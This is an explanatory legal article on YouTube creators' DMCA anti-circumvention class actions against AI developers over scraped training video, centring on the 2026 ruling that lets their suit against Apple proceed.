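# The Apple YouTube-scraping ruling and creators' lawsuits over AI training on online video

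## The lawsuits, the law they rest on and how YouTube delivers a video

Video generators are AI models that produce video from text or images, and companies train them on millions of existing clips. Since 2025, a group of YouTube creators has sued a series of AI developers in US federal courts, alleging that they took clips from YouTube without permission. The suits rest on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which bans circumventing certain digital locks. On 9 October 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the creators can proceed with their suit against Apple, as Wendy Davis reported in MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026).

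The plaintiffs are two companies and one individual. Ted Entertainment, the California company of Ethan and Hila Klein, runs the channels h3h3 Productions and H3 Podcast Highlights, which have over 2.6 million subscribers and 4 billion views. Matt Fisher posts golf videos, many of them lessons, on MrShortGame Golf, which has over 500,000 subscribers. The other company, Golfholics, runs a golf channel with over 130,000 subscribers. The figures come from the *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* that the three filed against Apple on 3 April 2026.

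The creators had already sued other companies before they sued Apple. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) against the chipmaker Nvidia is dated 26 November 2025. The creators sued ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on 23 December, according to its motion to dismiss (ByteDance, 2026), and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, on 23 January 2026. On the day they sued Apple, they also sued OpenAI over its video generator Sora and Amazon over its generator Nova Reel, in complaints that Law360's *YouTube Creators Say Amazon, OpenAI, Apple Scrape For AI* described as nearly identical. AI Law Wiki's *News Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* counts seven suits in total, including an earlier one against Meta. A California judge refused in October to dismiss the ByteDance case, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. OpenAI's motion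 to dismiss will not be heard until 17 December 2026, according to the cover of Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026).

The creators make a single claim against Apple. They allege that it trained a text-to-video model using a dataset that lists the addresses of YouTube videos but does not contain the videos, and that it got the videos by stream ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of audio or video that a site offers only for streaming. They do not sue for copyright infringement, apparently in part because most YouTube videos, as Ted Entertainment said in the complaint, are not registered with the U.S. Copyright Office. The owner of a US work generally needs a registration before suing for infringement. Section 1201 has no such requirement, so it can cover many creators who could not sue for infringement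 without first registering their videos.

That matters because the three plaintiffs want to represent those creators. Each suit is a proposed class action, which a few people bring on behalf of many others in the same position. The proposed class in the Apple case is a nationwide group of YouTube creators whose videos Apple allegedly scraped and trained on. A judge must approve a class before the case can go forward for everyone in it, and will consider, among other things, whether the members' claims raise common questions and whether the named plaintiffs are typical of the rest. Until then, the court has only the claims of Ted Entertainment, Fisher and Golfholics before it.

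The companies have answered with motions to dismiss, which ask the judge to end a case because the complaint states no valid claim. The judge rules from the complaint, before either side has to prove anything. According to Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the court accepts the well-pleaded facts as true, draws inferences in the plaintiffs' favor, and asks whether those facts "state a claim to relief that is plausible on its face." This bar is low, but the claim must be more than conceivable. The creators cite a California ruling that circumvention claims face no stricter test than others.

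The judge accepts the creators' factual allegations as true at this stage, but not their legal conclusions. If the creators allege that YouTube's servers refuse any request without a valid token, the judge assumes that the servers do so. Whether that refusal makes the token an "access control" is a question of law, which the judge decides without deferring to the creators. Much of the dispute in these cases is over legal labels like this one, so much of it can be argued before anyone has seen Apple's records. Because the creators haven't seen those records either, they plead how Apple obtained the videos "on information and belief," meaning that they believe the allegation on the evidence they have but do not know it firsthand. If a judge denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. No court in these cases has yet found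 that a company did what the creators allege.

### What section 1201 bans

Before 1998, US copyright law had no general ban on breaking a digital lock. Copying a work without permission could infringe copyright, but "the conduct of circumvention was never before made unlawful," a Senate committee wrote in a report that Apple (2026) quotes in its motion to dismiss. Congress changed this partly to comply with two international treaties and partly because it hoped copyright owners would put more of their work online if the law protected their digital locks.

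Section 1201(a)(1)(A) of the statute, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, reads, "No person shall circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work," and applies only to works protected by copyright law. A technological measure is any technical device or process that protects a work, such as encryption, a password or a token check. What the ban covers depends mostly on two definitions in section 1201(a)(3).

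The first defines circumvention as acting "without the authority of the copyright owner" to "descramble a scrambled work, to decrypt an encrypted work," or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a technological measure. Descrambling and decrypting involve breaking a measure, but the later verbs could also cover going around one, and the parties disagree about how far those verbs reach.

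Under the other definition, a measure "effectively controls access to a work" if, "in the ordinary course of its operation," it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment," again with the owner's authority, before a person can gain access. The definition sets no minimum strength for the measure, despite the word "effectively." *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned software that played an online game automatically. In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that an access control need only provide some degree of control. A measure can therefore count even if many people know how to get around it.

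Section 1201(b) deals with a different sort of measure, one that "effectively protects a right of a copyright owner." The main right in question is the right to make copies. A measure falls under this heading if it "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits the exercise of a right" that copyright gives the owner. Lawyers call such measures copy controls, or, in Apple's briefs, use controls. They limit what people can do with a work that they can already reach. For these the statute bans only trafficking, that is, making, importing, offering or providing tools for defeating the measure. U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* (2026), an introductory guide, sets out the difference in a grid much like this one:

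| Type of measure | Defeating it | Trafficking in tools to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Unlawful under section 1201(a)(1) | Unlawful under section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not unlawful in itself | Unlawful under section 1201(b) |

The cases depend on the lower left cell. Getting past the password on a music streaming service violates section 1201(a), but disabling the feature that stops someone from copying an e-book already on their device does not violate section 1201. The copy that follows may still infringe copyright. Apple cites a 1998 Copyright Office summary to argue that Congress left this gap deliberately, to balance authors' rights and the public interest.

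Apple is accused of downloading videos to train a model, and the case could depend on whether YouTube's measures control access to the videos or only restrict copying. The creators do not accuse Apple of trafficking in circumvention tools. If the measures control access, defeating them without authority was unlawful regardless of what Apple later did with the videos. If they only restrict copying, defeating them did not violate section 1201, and the complaint's only claim fails.

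A measure can also control both access and copying. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of DVD encryption, which stops people from playing the film on an unauthorized device and from copying it. The creators rely heavily on this possibility, because it means YouTube's measures could still be access controls even if they are shown to be copy controls.

Section 1201 also has permanent exemptions for, among other things, security testing, encryption research and certain acts by nonprofit libraries. In a rulemaking every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also lift the ban on circumventing access controls for particular lawful uses that it would otherwise hinder. Documentary filmmakers, for example, have an exemption for taking short excerpts from films. Ted Entertainment told the court that no exemption covers downloading millions of YouTube videos for commercial use and that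 Apple has not asked for one. Apple argues in its motion that the ban never applied, and does not rely on an exemption.

### The claim as a chain of premises

Put together, the statute and the complaint give an argument with five premises. The creators need all of them.

1. YouTube protects the videos with a technological measure.
2. That measure effectively controls access to the videos.
3. The defendant circumvented it.
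4. The defendant had no authority from the copyright owner to do so.
5. The violation injured the creators.

The first premise is easy to support at this stage because the complaint describes five measures in some detail and the judge takes the description as true. Apple disputes the second premise by arguing that a video anyone can watch has no access control, and that the measures do not "require" anything of viewers in the ordinary course, because viewers never notice them. It disputes the third by arguing that a person who ignores or satisfies a measure has not circumvented it.

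The fourth premise is odd because YouTube builds and runs the measures, while the statute refers to the authority of the copyright owner, who in these cases is the person who uploaded the video. To connect the two, the creators allege that when they upload a video they authorize and instruct YouTube to protect it. They also cite YouTube's terms of service, under which an uploader lets other users watch the video through YouTube's service but gives them no right to use it "independent of the Service." The terms also forbid scraping and unauthorized downloading. But breach of contract is not the same as circumvention, so the terms help the creators mainly as evidence of what they and YouTube permitted.

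The last premise comes from section 1203(a), which lets "any person injured" by a violation sue. The creators say that scraping brought them no advertising revenue, share of subscription income or view counts, and took away their control over their files.

The list of elements includes neither copyright infringement nor training. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY* that the right against circumventing access controls is independent of infringement, and Apple agrees that how a work is eventually used is not an element of the claim. A company could therefore lose one of these suits without any court deciding whether training an AI model on someone's video is lawful. A company that wins could still face an infringement suit over the same downloads.

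### How a video reaches the viewer

Whether the second and third premises hold depends on how YouTube delivers a video after a viewer clicks on it. The following account comes from the creators' April complaint against Apple and the amended version they filed on 14 July 2026.

When a creator uploads a video, YouTube stores the file on its servers, and the creator chooses whether the video is public, unlisted or private. Anyone can watch a public video without paying, usually with advertisements. Each video has two addresses. The page address, which viewers see and share, leads to the web page with the video on it. The player fetches the video data from the file address, which YouTube does not show to viewers.

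When the viewer opens the page address, YouTube sends the browser its player software and some data about the video. The data includes a scrambled component, which the player has to transform before it has a working file address and can make a valid request. The player does this automatically in the background.

The player then requests the video from YouTube's servers, using a temporary address and a token to show where the request comes from. If the checks succeed, the server sends a short segment of the video. The player keeps requesting segments, each of which needs its own authorized request, and joins them into continuous playback. It discards each segment after showing it. According to the amended complaint, the viewer's device never holds the assembled video during ordinary streaming in a form that the viewer can find, open, copy or export.

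YouTube sells a download option to Premium subscribers, but the creators say it makes little difference. Downloads work only in YouTube's app, subscribers cannot move them to another device, and they expire after a limited time.

Apple argues that the same sequence does give viewers access to the video. Someone who reads a book one page at a time has access to the book, it says, and so does someone who hears a song over four minutes of radio. Viewers likewise get the entire video in the order they would watch it anyway. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a viewer sees the whole work but never receives the file. The two sides disagree about which of those facts the word "access" refers to.

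### The five measures

The creators name five measures and allege that each is a separate access control, so that circumventing any one of them is enough for liability. If they are right, a defendant has to defeat the allegations about all five to end the case.

Both sides group the measures in roughly the same way. The rolling cipher, session addresses and proof-of-origin tokens operate whenever someone plays a video, and Apple calls them "Playback Connectors." IP blocking and CAPTCHA tests, which Apple calls "Automation Detectors," apply when traffic looks automated. The difference is relevant to the statute's phrase "ordinary course" because an ordinary viewer triggers the first three with every video but may never trigger the other two.

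**The rolling cipher** is YouTube's regularly changing scrambling of the file address. It tests whether the software requesting a video can perform the transformation built into YouTube's player. Without that transformation, the creators allege, the server will not deliver the file. Ted Entertainment compared the cipher to a lock that keeps changing its combination. Apple answers that the cipher scrambles only the address and that the file itself is neither scrambled nor encrypted. The creators reply that the address is the only way to reach the work on YouTube's servers, and that a lock on a door controls access to a room even if the room's contents are not encrypted. Apple's argument has some support in the definition of circumvention, which includes decrypting an encrypted *work*. The creators can rely on the definition of an access control, which depends only on what a person must apply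 to reach the work.

After the player solves the cipher, YouTube issues a **short-lived session address**, which is cryptographically signed and valid for one playback session. The address contains an expiry time and details identifying the requesting software, and the server checks both. Once the time runs out or the session ends, the server rejects the request and the player needs fresh authorization. This limits when and from where someone can request the file. Apple reads the complaint as describing a permanent, public file address underneath the temporary one, and argues that renewing an expired address is how the system is meant to work. That reading seems hard to reconcile with the creators' allegation that the server will not deliver the file without the authorized steps. Engineers could settle this factual question fairly quickly, but a judge does not hear from them when deciding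 a motion to dismiss.

**Proof-of-origin tokens** are small pieces of cryptographic data that YouTube's player generates during playback and attaches to its requests. The server checks them to see whether a request comes from an approved player. In the April complaint, Ted Entertainment alleged that requests with missing, forged or replayed tokens are "denied or degraded." Under that wording, some of those requests may get a poorer response rather than a refusal, which could matter once the parties have evidence about how strictly YouTube enforces the check. Apple stresses that the server accepts a valid token no matter who presents it.

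**IP blocking and rate limiting** depend on behavior over time. YouTube tracks how many requests come from each IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, and how often they come. Above certain thresholds, it can slow the requests down, deny them or block the address altogether. The creators call this an access control because a blocked address can't get any videos, whether to watch or to download. Apple sees it as a rule for visitors who already have access, since a visitor blocked for making too many requests must have had access before, and the complaint itself refers to conditions on *continued* access.

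**CAPTCHA tests** are puzzles meant to tell people from software. YouTube may present one when traffic looks automated or suspicious. The creators allege that until the visitor completes it, the visitor's software cannot obtain the data it needs to retrieve the video. The test checks whether a human is present, not who the visitor is or whether they have permission to watch. Someone who watches videos at a normal pace may never see one.

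## The case against Apple and the October 2026 decision

The creators sued Apple on 3 April 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case number 3:26-cv-02936-RS). Apple moved to dismiss the suit twice, and the creators rewrote their complaint once. Richard Seeborg, the court's chief judge, ruled a little over six months after the creators sued.

### What the creators allege about Apple

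The creators connect Apple to their videos through a research paper, *STIV*, dated December 2024, which describes a model that generates video from text and images. According to Ted Entertainment, fourteen of the paper's co-authors are Apple employees. In the April complaint, the creators treat a phrase from the paper's section on data, "our data sources include Panda-70M," as an admission. Panda-70M is a dataset of YouTube clips that Snap compiled from an earlier dataset, HD-VILA-100M, and released in 2024.

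The creators call Apple's text-to-video model "Apple AI Video," which is their own label. They allege that the model is "not a research tool" and that Apple plans to sell it, but they do not name any Apple product that uses it. The paper is evidence that Apple's researchers trained a model, but not that Apple plans to sell it. The creators may not need to prove a commercial plan to win, because the ban on circumvention covers research as well as business, apart from specific exemptions that Apple has not invoked. Snap's terms for Panda-70M, however, allow only non-commercial research, though the creators say that Snap had no rights in the videos to grant or withhold.

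The dataset lists about 70.8 million clips from 3,098,462 YouTube videos. It gives a time stamp for each clip and the URL and ID of the source video, but contains no footage. The creators allege that Apple downloaded millions of the videos from YouTube.

The dataset identifies each video, so creators can check whether it includes theirs. Ted Entertainment counted 155 videos from h3h3 Productions, 283 from H3 Podcast Highlights, 62 from Golfholics and 8 from Fisher's channel. These 508 videos are about one in every 6,100 in the dataset. Most of the plaintiffs' work may not be in it. Ted Entertainment has published over 5,800 videos on YouTube, and the count includes fewer than 8% of them. The creators attached lists of their videos to the complaint and stated that they had uploaded them only to YouTube. If so, Apple could not have found the videos on another site where the creators had posted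 them.

A video's presence on the list does not prove that Apple downloaded it. It is hard to see how Apple could have trained on Panda-70M without copies of at least some of the videos, but the creators' quotation from the paper leaves open whether Apple used the whole dataset, and some videos may have gone offline before Apple tried to fetch them. The quotation also leaves open who downloaded the videos. If Apple received copies from another company, that company, rather than Apple, may have bypassed YouTube's measures. The creators seem to have anticipated this problem, since they allege that Apple acted "directly and through agents, contractors, and affiliates" and want to examine any purchases of data from third parties.

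The plaintiffs allege that Apple downloaded the videos with yt-dlp, a free, open-source program, or something substantially similar. According to the complaint, the program unscrambles a file address the way YouTube's player does, retrieves the audio and video, and merges them into one file. To avoid YouTube's limits on heavy traffic, Apple allegedly ran the downloads on virtual machines, simulated computers that a company can create in large numbers, and switched IP addresses whenever YouTube blocked one.

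The creators do not cite an Apple document, employee or code as evidence for any of this. They argue that a single machine with a fixed IP address would have been blocked almost immediately, and that the number of videos "makes any alternative explanation implausible." Some of the complaint's wording seems to come from their suits against other companies, because it refers to "either dataset" and "any one of the datasets" but names only one that Apple used. The creators also allege that Apple scraped YouTube independently and used other, undisclosed datasets, but they give no details. The evidence specific to Apple therefore consists mostly of the paper and the list.

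Ted Entertainment seems to have overstated the number of circumventions. It alleged that extracting each clip requires a new visit to the source video, and so a separate act of circumvention. But a developer could download each video once and cut all of its clips from that copy, so using the whole dataset would take about three million downloads instead of 70 million. That could greatly reduce damages if the creators win, because the statute sets damages for each act of circumvention.

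### Two motions and an amended complaint

Apple responded on 1 July with its *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss or Strike* (2026), which proposed a hearing on 6 August. Apple's lead lawyer is Dale Cendali of the firm Kirkland & Ellis. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Apple, now represented by Dale Cendali, asks court to dismiss DMCA claim* (2026) pointed out that Cendali also represents the copyright owner, the publisher Thomson Reuters, in its case against the AI company ROSS Intelligence.

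Apple mainly argued that anyone can watch the creators' videos on YouTube. "No password. No payment. No lock. No key," its lawyers wrote, as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Filed by Three YouTube Channels* (2026). If the judge let the claim proceed, Apple wanted him at least to strike the creators' request for an injunction against copyright infringement, since they had not sued for infringement.

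The creators replaced the April complaint on 14 July instead of defending it. Federal rules let a plaintiff amend a complaint once without permission soon after a motion to dismiss, and the judge then considers the new version. The amended complaint makes the same single claim but describes YouTube's delivery system in more detail. For example, it adds that YouTube encrypts videos that subscribers save in its app to watch offline. Apple replied that this detail did not help the creators' case, because they do not allege that Apple got the videos through the app.

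The April complaint also continued to cause the creators some trouble. In it, they had written that the video streams and underlying data make up the copyrighted work and "are not distinct from it," but their case relies on a difference between watching a video and obtaining its file. Apple argued that a party cannot contradict its own earlier statements by amending a complaint. If the video and the file are the same work, it said, then anyone who can watch the video already has access to that work. The creators can answer that two ways of reaching the same work may still have different locks, which would return the dispute to the meaning of "access."

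Apple filed its second motion on 28 July, with a hearing date of 1 October. This time it asked Seeborg to dismiss the case "with prejudice," which would have stopped the creators from amending their complaint again. Apple repeated the three arguments from its first motion: that YouTube's measures restrict the use of a video rather than access to it, that they require nothing of ordinary viewers, and that ignoring or complying with them is not circumvention.

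None of these arguments requires Apple to deny that it downloaded the videos, and Apple took no position on whether the creators' account is true.

The creators say that Apple used yt-dlp to find the hidden file addresses. Apple argued that this made little sense because, by its reading, they also allege that it already had an index with the same information and so had no reason to use a descrambling tool. This objection works only if the index, Panda-70M, lists file addresses. The complaint does not specify which kind it contains, but it describes a user giving yt-dlp the address of each target video and getting the file in return, which suggests page addresses. Those would have identified the videos without giving Apple a way to fetch the files.

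If file addresses expire, as the creators allege, a dataset from 2024 is unlikely to contain working ones, unless Apple is right that a permanent address lies underneath. Snap has made the dataset public, so either side could probably open it and check which kind of address it lists.

The creators, by then also represented by the large trial firm Susman Godfrey, filed their opposition on 24 August. Ted Entertainment answered that a measure can control access to a file even if YouTube lets people watch the video, that the statute does not require viewers to notice the measure, and that using a tool such as yt-dlp amounts to picking a lock.

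Much of the opposition rests on rulings in other cases. The creators told Seeborg that at least eight decisions had rejected Apple's arguments about YouTube's measures. Judges had issued three of them in the previous week, including one on 19 August in the creators' own case against Snap. The count reaches eight only if it includes a Connecticut ruling that the creators cite as comparable support, not as a direct match. Apple tried to distinguish *Cordova v. Huneault*, a January 2026 decision from Seeborg's district. It said that the defendants there had ignored what the complaint alleged, while Apple was relying on the creators' allegations.

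Seeborg had to follow Ninth Circuit precedent but not those eight decisions, since one trial judge's ruling does not bind another. Both sides cited the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY v. Blizzard* throughout their briefs. The creators also relied heavily on *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that decrypted DVDs. Still, several other judges had recently ruled in creators' favor on similar allegations, and Apple was asking Seeborg to depart from those rulings.

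### The ruling of 9 October

Seeborg let the claim go ahead on Friday, 9 October, as MediaPost reported. That was eight days after the date set for the hearing.

Apple presented its three arguments as independent reasons to dismiss the case. If Seeborg had accepted any one of them for all five of YouTube's measures, the creators' only claim would have failed. The claim survived, so none of them was enough to end the case.

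The creators' claim can survive on a single measure, so the result does not mean that Seeborg agreed with them on every point, or establish that all five measures count as access controls. Apple may be able to narrow the list later.

The creators' opposition describes two August rulings that rejected arguments at this stage in different ways. In record companies' case against the music generator Suno, Judge Saylor in Massachusetts held that the dispute over access and copying "cannot be resolved on the pleadings," which postponed the question until there is evidence. In the Snap case, Judge Birotte went further and held that the creators had adequately alleged that YouTube's measures control access by allowing it only through YouTube's streaming system.

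If the judge postponed the question, Apple can make the same argument again with evidence about how YouTube works. If the judge accepted the creators' reading of the statute, Apple is left mainly with factual defenses, such as showing that the measures do not work as the creators describe or that Apple never got past them. The claim's survival is consistent with either approach.

### What comes next

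Apple must now admit or deny each allegation, including that it downloaded videos from the Panda-70M list, or state that it doesn't know enough to do either. Federal rules give a defendant 14 days to answer a complaint after losing a motion to dismiss, unless the judge sets another deadline. A denial would show which facts are in dispute but would not settle whether Apple scraped anything.

Apple holds most of the evidence on that question. Its download logs, code and storage records could show how many of the listed videos it obtained, when, and with what tools. They could also show whether the copies came from YouTube or another company, and whether the 508 videos were among them. If Apple never had those videos, the three plaintiffs would have a serious problem, even if Apple had scraped other people's videos.

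YouTube, which is not a party to the case, is better placed to show whether the measures actually control access. Its engineers know what the servers do when a request arrives without a valid token or uses an old file address. The creators have so far relied on their own description of the system and on public statements. Their complaint quotes YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, who told Bloomberg in 2024, while discussing OpenAI, that downloading "transcripts or video bits" would be "a clear violation of our terms of service." The remark supports the creators' position that YouTube does not permit scraping, but it is not evidence of whether the measures control access.

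The creators must also persuade Seeborg to approve a class. Ted Entertainment estimated in April that the class would have thousands of members, and argued that the parties could identify them by matching the addresses in the dataset to YouTube channels. The creators say a class makes sense because Apple treated every video the same way and fed them all into the same model. That argument is reasonable if Apple used one automated process for all the videos, which only Apple's records can confirm.

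The proposed class definition may need work. It covers people in the United States who created or hold rights in YouTube videos that Apple obtained "through circumvention of YouTube's TPMs," or technological protection measures. Whether Apple circumvented anything is one of the main questions in the case, so nobody could be certain who belongs to the class until a court had answered it. Matching videos to channels would not fully solve the problem either, because whoever runs a channel does not always own the copyright in everything on it. The creators reserved the right to change the definition before they ask Seeborg to approve it.

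Another dispute over the complaint is likely. In its July motion, Apple said that if the case survived, it would again ask the judge to strike parts of the relief that the creators want. Apple generally cannot appeal a ruling like Seeborg's until the case is over, although a judge can permit an earlier appeal on an important and disputed question of law. As of early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported an appeal, a settlement or a decision on the class.

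## Whether a video anyone can watch is behind an access control

Seeborg let the claim against Apple proceed even though anyone with an internet connection can watch the creators' videos. Apple had argued that this alone should end the case, because people cannot break into a place already open to them. Snap made nearly the same argument to another California judge, and Ted Entertainment (2026) answers it again in the case against OpenAI.

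Apple explains its reading of the statute with a painting. An owner who locks the painting in an opaque black box stops everyone from seeing it, photocopying it or using it in any other way until someone opens the box. A museum that shows the same painting in a glass box lets visitors see it but stops them from running it through a photocopier. Apple equates the black box with an access control under section 1201(a) and the glass box with a copy control under section 1201(b). Its argument has three steps:

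1. Section 1201(a) covers only black boxes, meaning measures that block all use of a work until someone gets past them.
2. The public can already watch the creators' videos, and a person who can watch a video has access to it.
3. YouTube's measures therefore restrict only some uses, such as downloading. They are glass boxes, and section 1201(b) does not ban the act of defeating one.

### How MDY v. Blizzard divides the two provisions

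Apple's main authority for the first step is *MDY v. Blizzard*, a Ninth Circuit decision about software that plays World of Warcraft. To explain why Congress wrote two provisions, the court noted that reading or viewing a work does not infringe copyright. Someone who bypasses a password to read a book violates none of the author's exclusive rights, so a law that protected only those rights would not cover the bypass. The court therefore treated section 1201(a) as a separate right, and held that judges must read the two provisions so that neither is superfluous.

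To show the difference, the court quoted two examples from a Senate committee. A measure that lets people read "the plain text of the work" but stops them from copying it falls under section 1201(b). A measure that limits who can access the plain text but does nothing to stop copying falls under section 1201(a). Apple argues that YouTube's measures match the first example. If such measures also counted as access controls, it says, there would be no distinction between the two provisions.

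The committee's examples are easy cases, though, because each measure has only one function. The Ninth Circuit recognized in the same opinion that a measure could both control access and protect against infringement. Ted Entertainment also points out that Congress wrote "effectively controls access," not "effectively prevents access." Under *MDY*, some degree of control is enough, so a measure can qualify without keeping everyone out.

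The creators can accept Apple's metaphor and still argue that the videos are behind an access control. They allege that YouTube's servers do not deliver a video until the player has solved the rolling cipher and presented a valid token. If so, every video starts in a black box, and viewers see a glass box only because YouTube's player opens the black one each time they press play.

Under their reading, section 1201(b) would still cover some protections, such as a feature that stops people from copying an e-book they have already downloaded. But it would add little on streaming sites, where a company can usually build its protection against downloading into the process that delivers the stream. Apple's concern about overlap is reasonable, even if neither provision becomes completely redundant.

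### Watching a work and having access to it

The second step in Apple's argument is that watching a video counts as accessing it. The creators gave this some support when they wrote in their amended complaint that YouTube "grants the public one narrow form of access to a given work." Apple adds that section 1201(a) protects access to a *work*, and that copyright law distinguishes a work from the copies that contain it. A viewer who watches a golf lesson to the end has seen the whole work. The file on YouTube's server contains the same lesson, so in Apple's view the viewer already has access to everything that section 1201(a) protects.

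Ted Entertainment replies that Congress wrote "access" rather than "view" or "watch," and cites a dictionary that defines access as the "freedom or ability to obtain or make use of something." The definition supports Ted Entertainment because ordinary viewers cannot obtain the file, but it also supports Apple because a person who streams a video is surely making use of it. It suggests that people can have access to a work in more than one way, and it does not exclude watching.

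The creators' better argument is that an owner can set different conditions for different copies of one work. A studio could show a film for free in a public park and keep the reel in a locked room. Someone who had watched the film in the park would still be breaking in if they forced the door. Ted Entertainment makes a similar argument in the OpenAI case, saying that section 1201 protects access to a work "as embodied in a digital copy."

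*MDY* gives this idea some support. The Ninth Circuit examined World of Warcraft part by part and found that Blizzard's anti-cheating program, Warden, did not control access to the game's code or to its individual images and sounds, which players could reach on their own computers. Warden did control access to the changing experience of playing online with other people. Apple replies that those were different elements of the game, while a YouTube stream and the file behind it contain the same video. The distinction is fair because a person who gets the file sees nothing that an ordinary viewer could not.

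Apple also relies on a 1998 House committee report. The committee wrote that the ban does not cover what people do after obtaining "authorized access to a copy of a work," even if they then circumvent further measures. Apple argues that the creators gave the public authorized access by posting the videos, so whatever viewers do next is outside section 1201(a).

The committee's wording fits a person who has bought a disc or downloaded an e-book. It less clearly fits a YouTube viewer, whose device, according to the creators, never holds a complete copy. Apple could answer that the stream gives the viewer access to the copy on YouTube's server. But Apple would then be relying on access to a copy after insisting that the statute concerns works, not copies.

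### Downloading as a use

For the third step, Apple can cite two descriptions of something close to YouTube as a matter for section 1201(b). Marybeth Peters, then head of the Copyright Office, told a House subcommittee in 1997 that measures under that provision might include "a technology that blocks users from downloading copies." In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a dispute over printer cartridges, the Sixth Circuit gave the example of "streaming media, which permits users to view or watch a copyrighted work" but stops them from downloading a permanent copy. Apple adds that downloading falls under the owner's right to make copies, and that the creators allege YouTube adopted its measures to "impede the downloading of audiovisual content."

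The *Lexmark* passage describes almost exactly what Apple says YouTube does. But it was an illustration in a case that did not involve streaming, and the Sixth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California. Peters was describing a bill that Congress had not yet passed. Neither the court nor Peters considered a measure that viewers' software must also satisfy to stream a video. Their remarks are evidence of how people understood the two provisions at the time, but judges can give them little weight.

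Apple's closest California authority is *Hattler v. Ashton*, an unpublished decision from April 2017. The court read section 1201(a) as not covering technologies that let people reach a work but stop them from copying it. It dismissed the claim because nobody disputed that the public could reach the works, and it refused to let the plaintiff amend. Ted Entertainment gave Seeborg a copy of Hattler's complaint. According to the creators, Hattler alleged that the defendants had circumvented "the technological measures" on his websites but never identified those measures. Without a description of the measures, the court could hardly have found an access control, however it read section 1201(a).

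*Lasica v. AOL* (2015), which Apple also cites, has a similar weakness. The plaintiff had posted a photograph on Flickr under a license that banned commercial use, and AOL copied it. He did not allege that any technical measure controlled access to the photograph, and his claim was under section 1201(b). The creators describe five technical measures in addition to YouTube's terms.

The creators' main answer to the third step, however, is that YouTube's measures restrict watching as well as downloading. They say that Apple would have violated section 1201(a), and that they would have lost advertising revenue, even if Apple had defeated the rolling cipher only to stream the videos in its own player, without saving anything. A measure that stops unapproved players from showing a video does more than prevent copying, even if YouTube adopted it mainly to stop downloads. The statutory definition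 depends on what a measure requires when it operates and does not mention why it was installed.

### Disney v. VidAngel

The most serious obstacle for Apple is *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017), because it is a Ninth Circuit decision and trial judges in California must follow it. VidAngel ran a streaming service that cut sex, violence and bad language from films at its customers' request. It bought DVDs and Blu-ray discs, decrypted them with software, copied the films to its computers and streamed the filtered versions. Disney and other studios sued for copyright infringement and circumvention. A trial judge ordered VidAngel to stop while the case continued, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that order.

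The studios encrypted the films on their discs. Only players from licensed manufacturers could lawfully decrypt a disc, "and then only for playback, not for copying," as Ted Entertainment quotes the court. VidAngel argued that people who bought a disc had the studios' permission to decrypt it, since they had to decrypt it to watch the film. It also argued that the encryption could only be a copy control, because buyers could already watch the film on an ordinary player.

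The court rejected both arguments. Buyers had permission to watch their discs on a licensed player, but that did not give them permission to decrypt the discs in other ways. VidAngel also did not escape the ban "simply because there are authorized ways to access the Studios' works." The court compared decrypting a disc to obtain a digital copy with breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a film. It added that the same measure can be both an access control and a copy control. Someone who decrypts a film and then reproduces it can be separately liable for circumvention and infringement.

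This ruling makes the general form of Apple's argument hard to sustain, because permission to watch a work in one way does not by itself remove the protection against accessing it in another. The ruling also weakens *Association for Information Media and Equipment v. Regents of the University of California* (2012), which Apple cites and on which the court in *Lasica* relied. In the 2012 case, the university had circumvented the protection on DVDs to copy them, and a trial judge found no violation because it already had lawful access to the discs. Under *VidAngel*, lawfully owning a disc is no defense to decrypting it without permission.

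Apple also cites *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished scraping a public website from breaking and entering. That case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. In *VidAngel*, the court declined to use cases about that act to interpret section 1201, so *hiQ* probably does not support Apple's reading of the section.

The Copyright Office calls measures that control both access and copying "merged access and copy controls," and in 2017 it rejected a proposal to make exemptions for them easier to obtain. Not every court has treated the two categories as overlapping. In Reddit's New York suit over scraped Google results, the judge dismissed a section 1201(b) claim after classing Google's anti-bot system as an access control, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). That ruling does not help Apple, because the system counted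 as an access control even though human users could freely see the results it protected from bots.

Apple accepts that a measure can both control access to a work and limit what people do with it, but argues that it must control access first, for example by encrypting the work. It says YouTube's measures fail this test because the creators gave the public access to their videos despite them. The question is then how closely a YouTube video resembles an encrypted disc.

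### How far the DVD comparison holds

The encryption on a DVD covers the film itself. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a New York case about a program for decrypting DVDs, the court explained that nobody could access a protected film without the three keys the software required. Someone with the disc but no keys has the film's data but cannot watch it. The creators allege encryption only of the addresses of YouTube's ordinary video files, not of the files themselves.

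Apple compares YouTube's measures to maps that show where to find an unencrypted file. It argues that a company that already knows the location can go there without unlocking anything. The creators compare the measures to a locked door, which controls access to whatever is in the room. Section 1201(a), including its definition of an access control, does not require the owner to encrypt the work.

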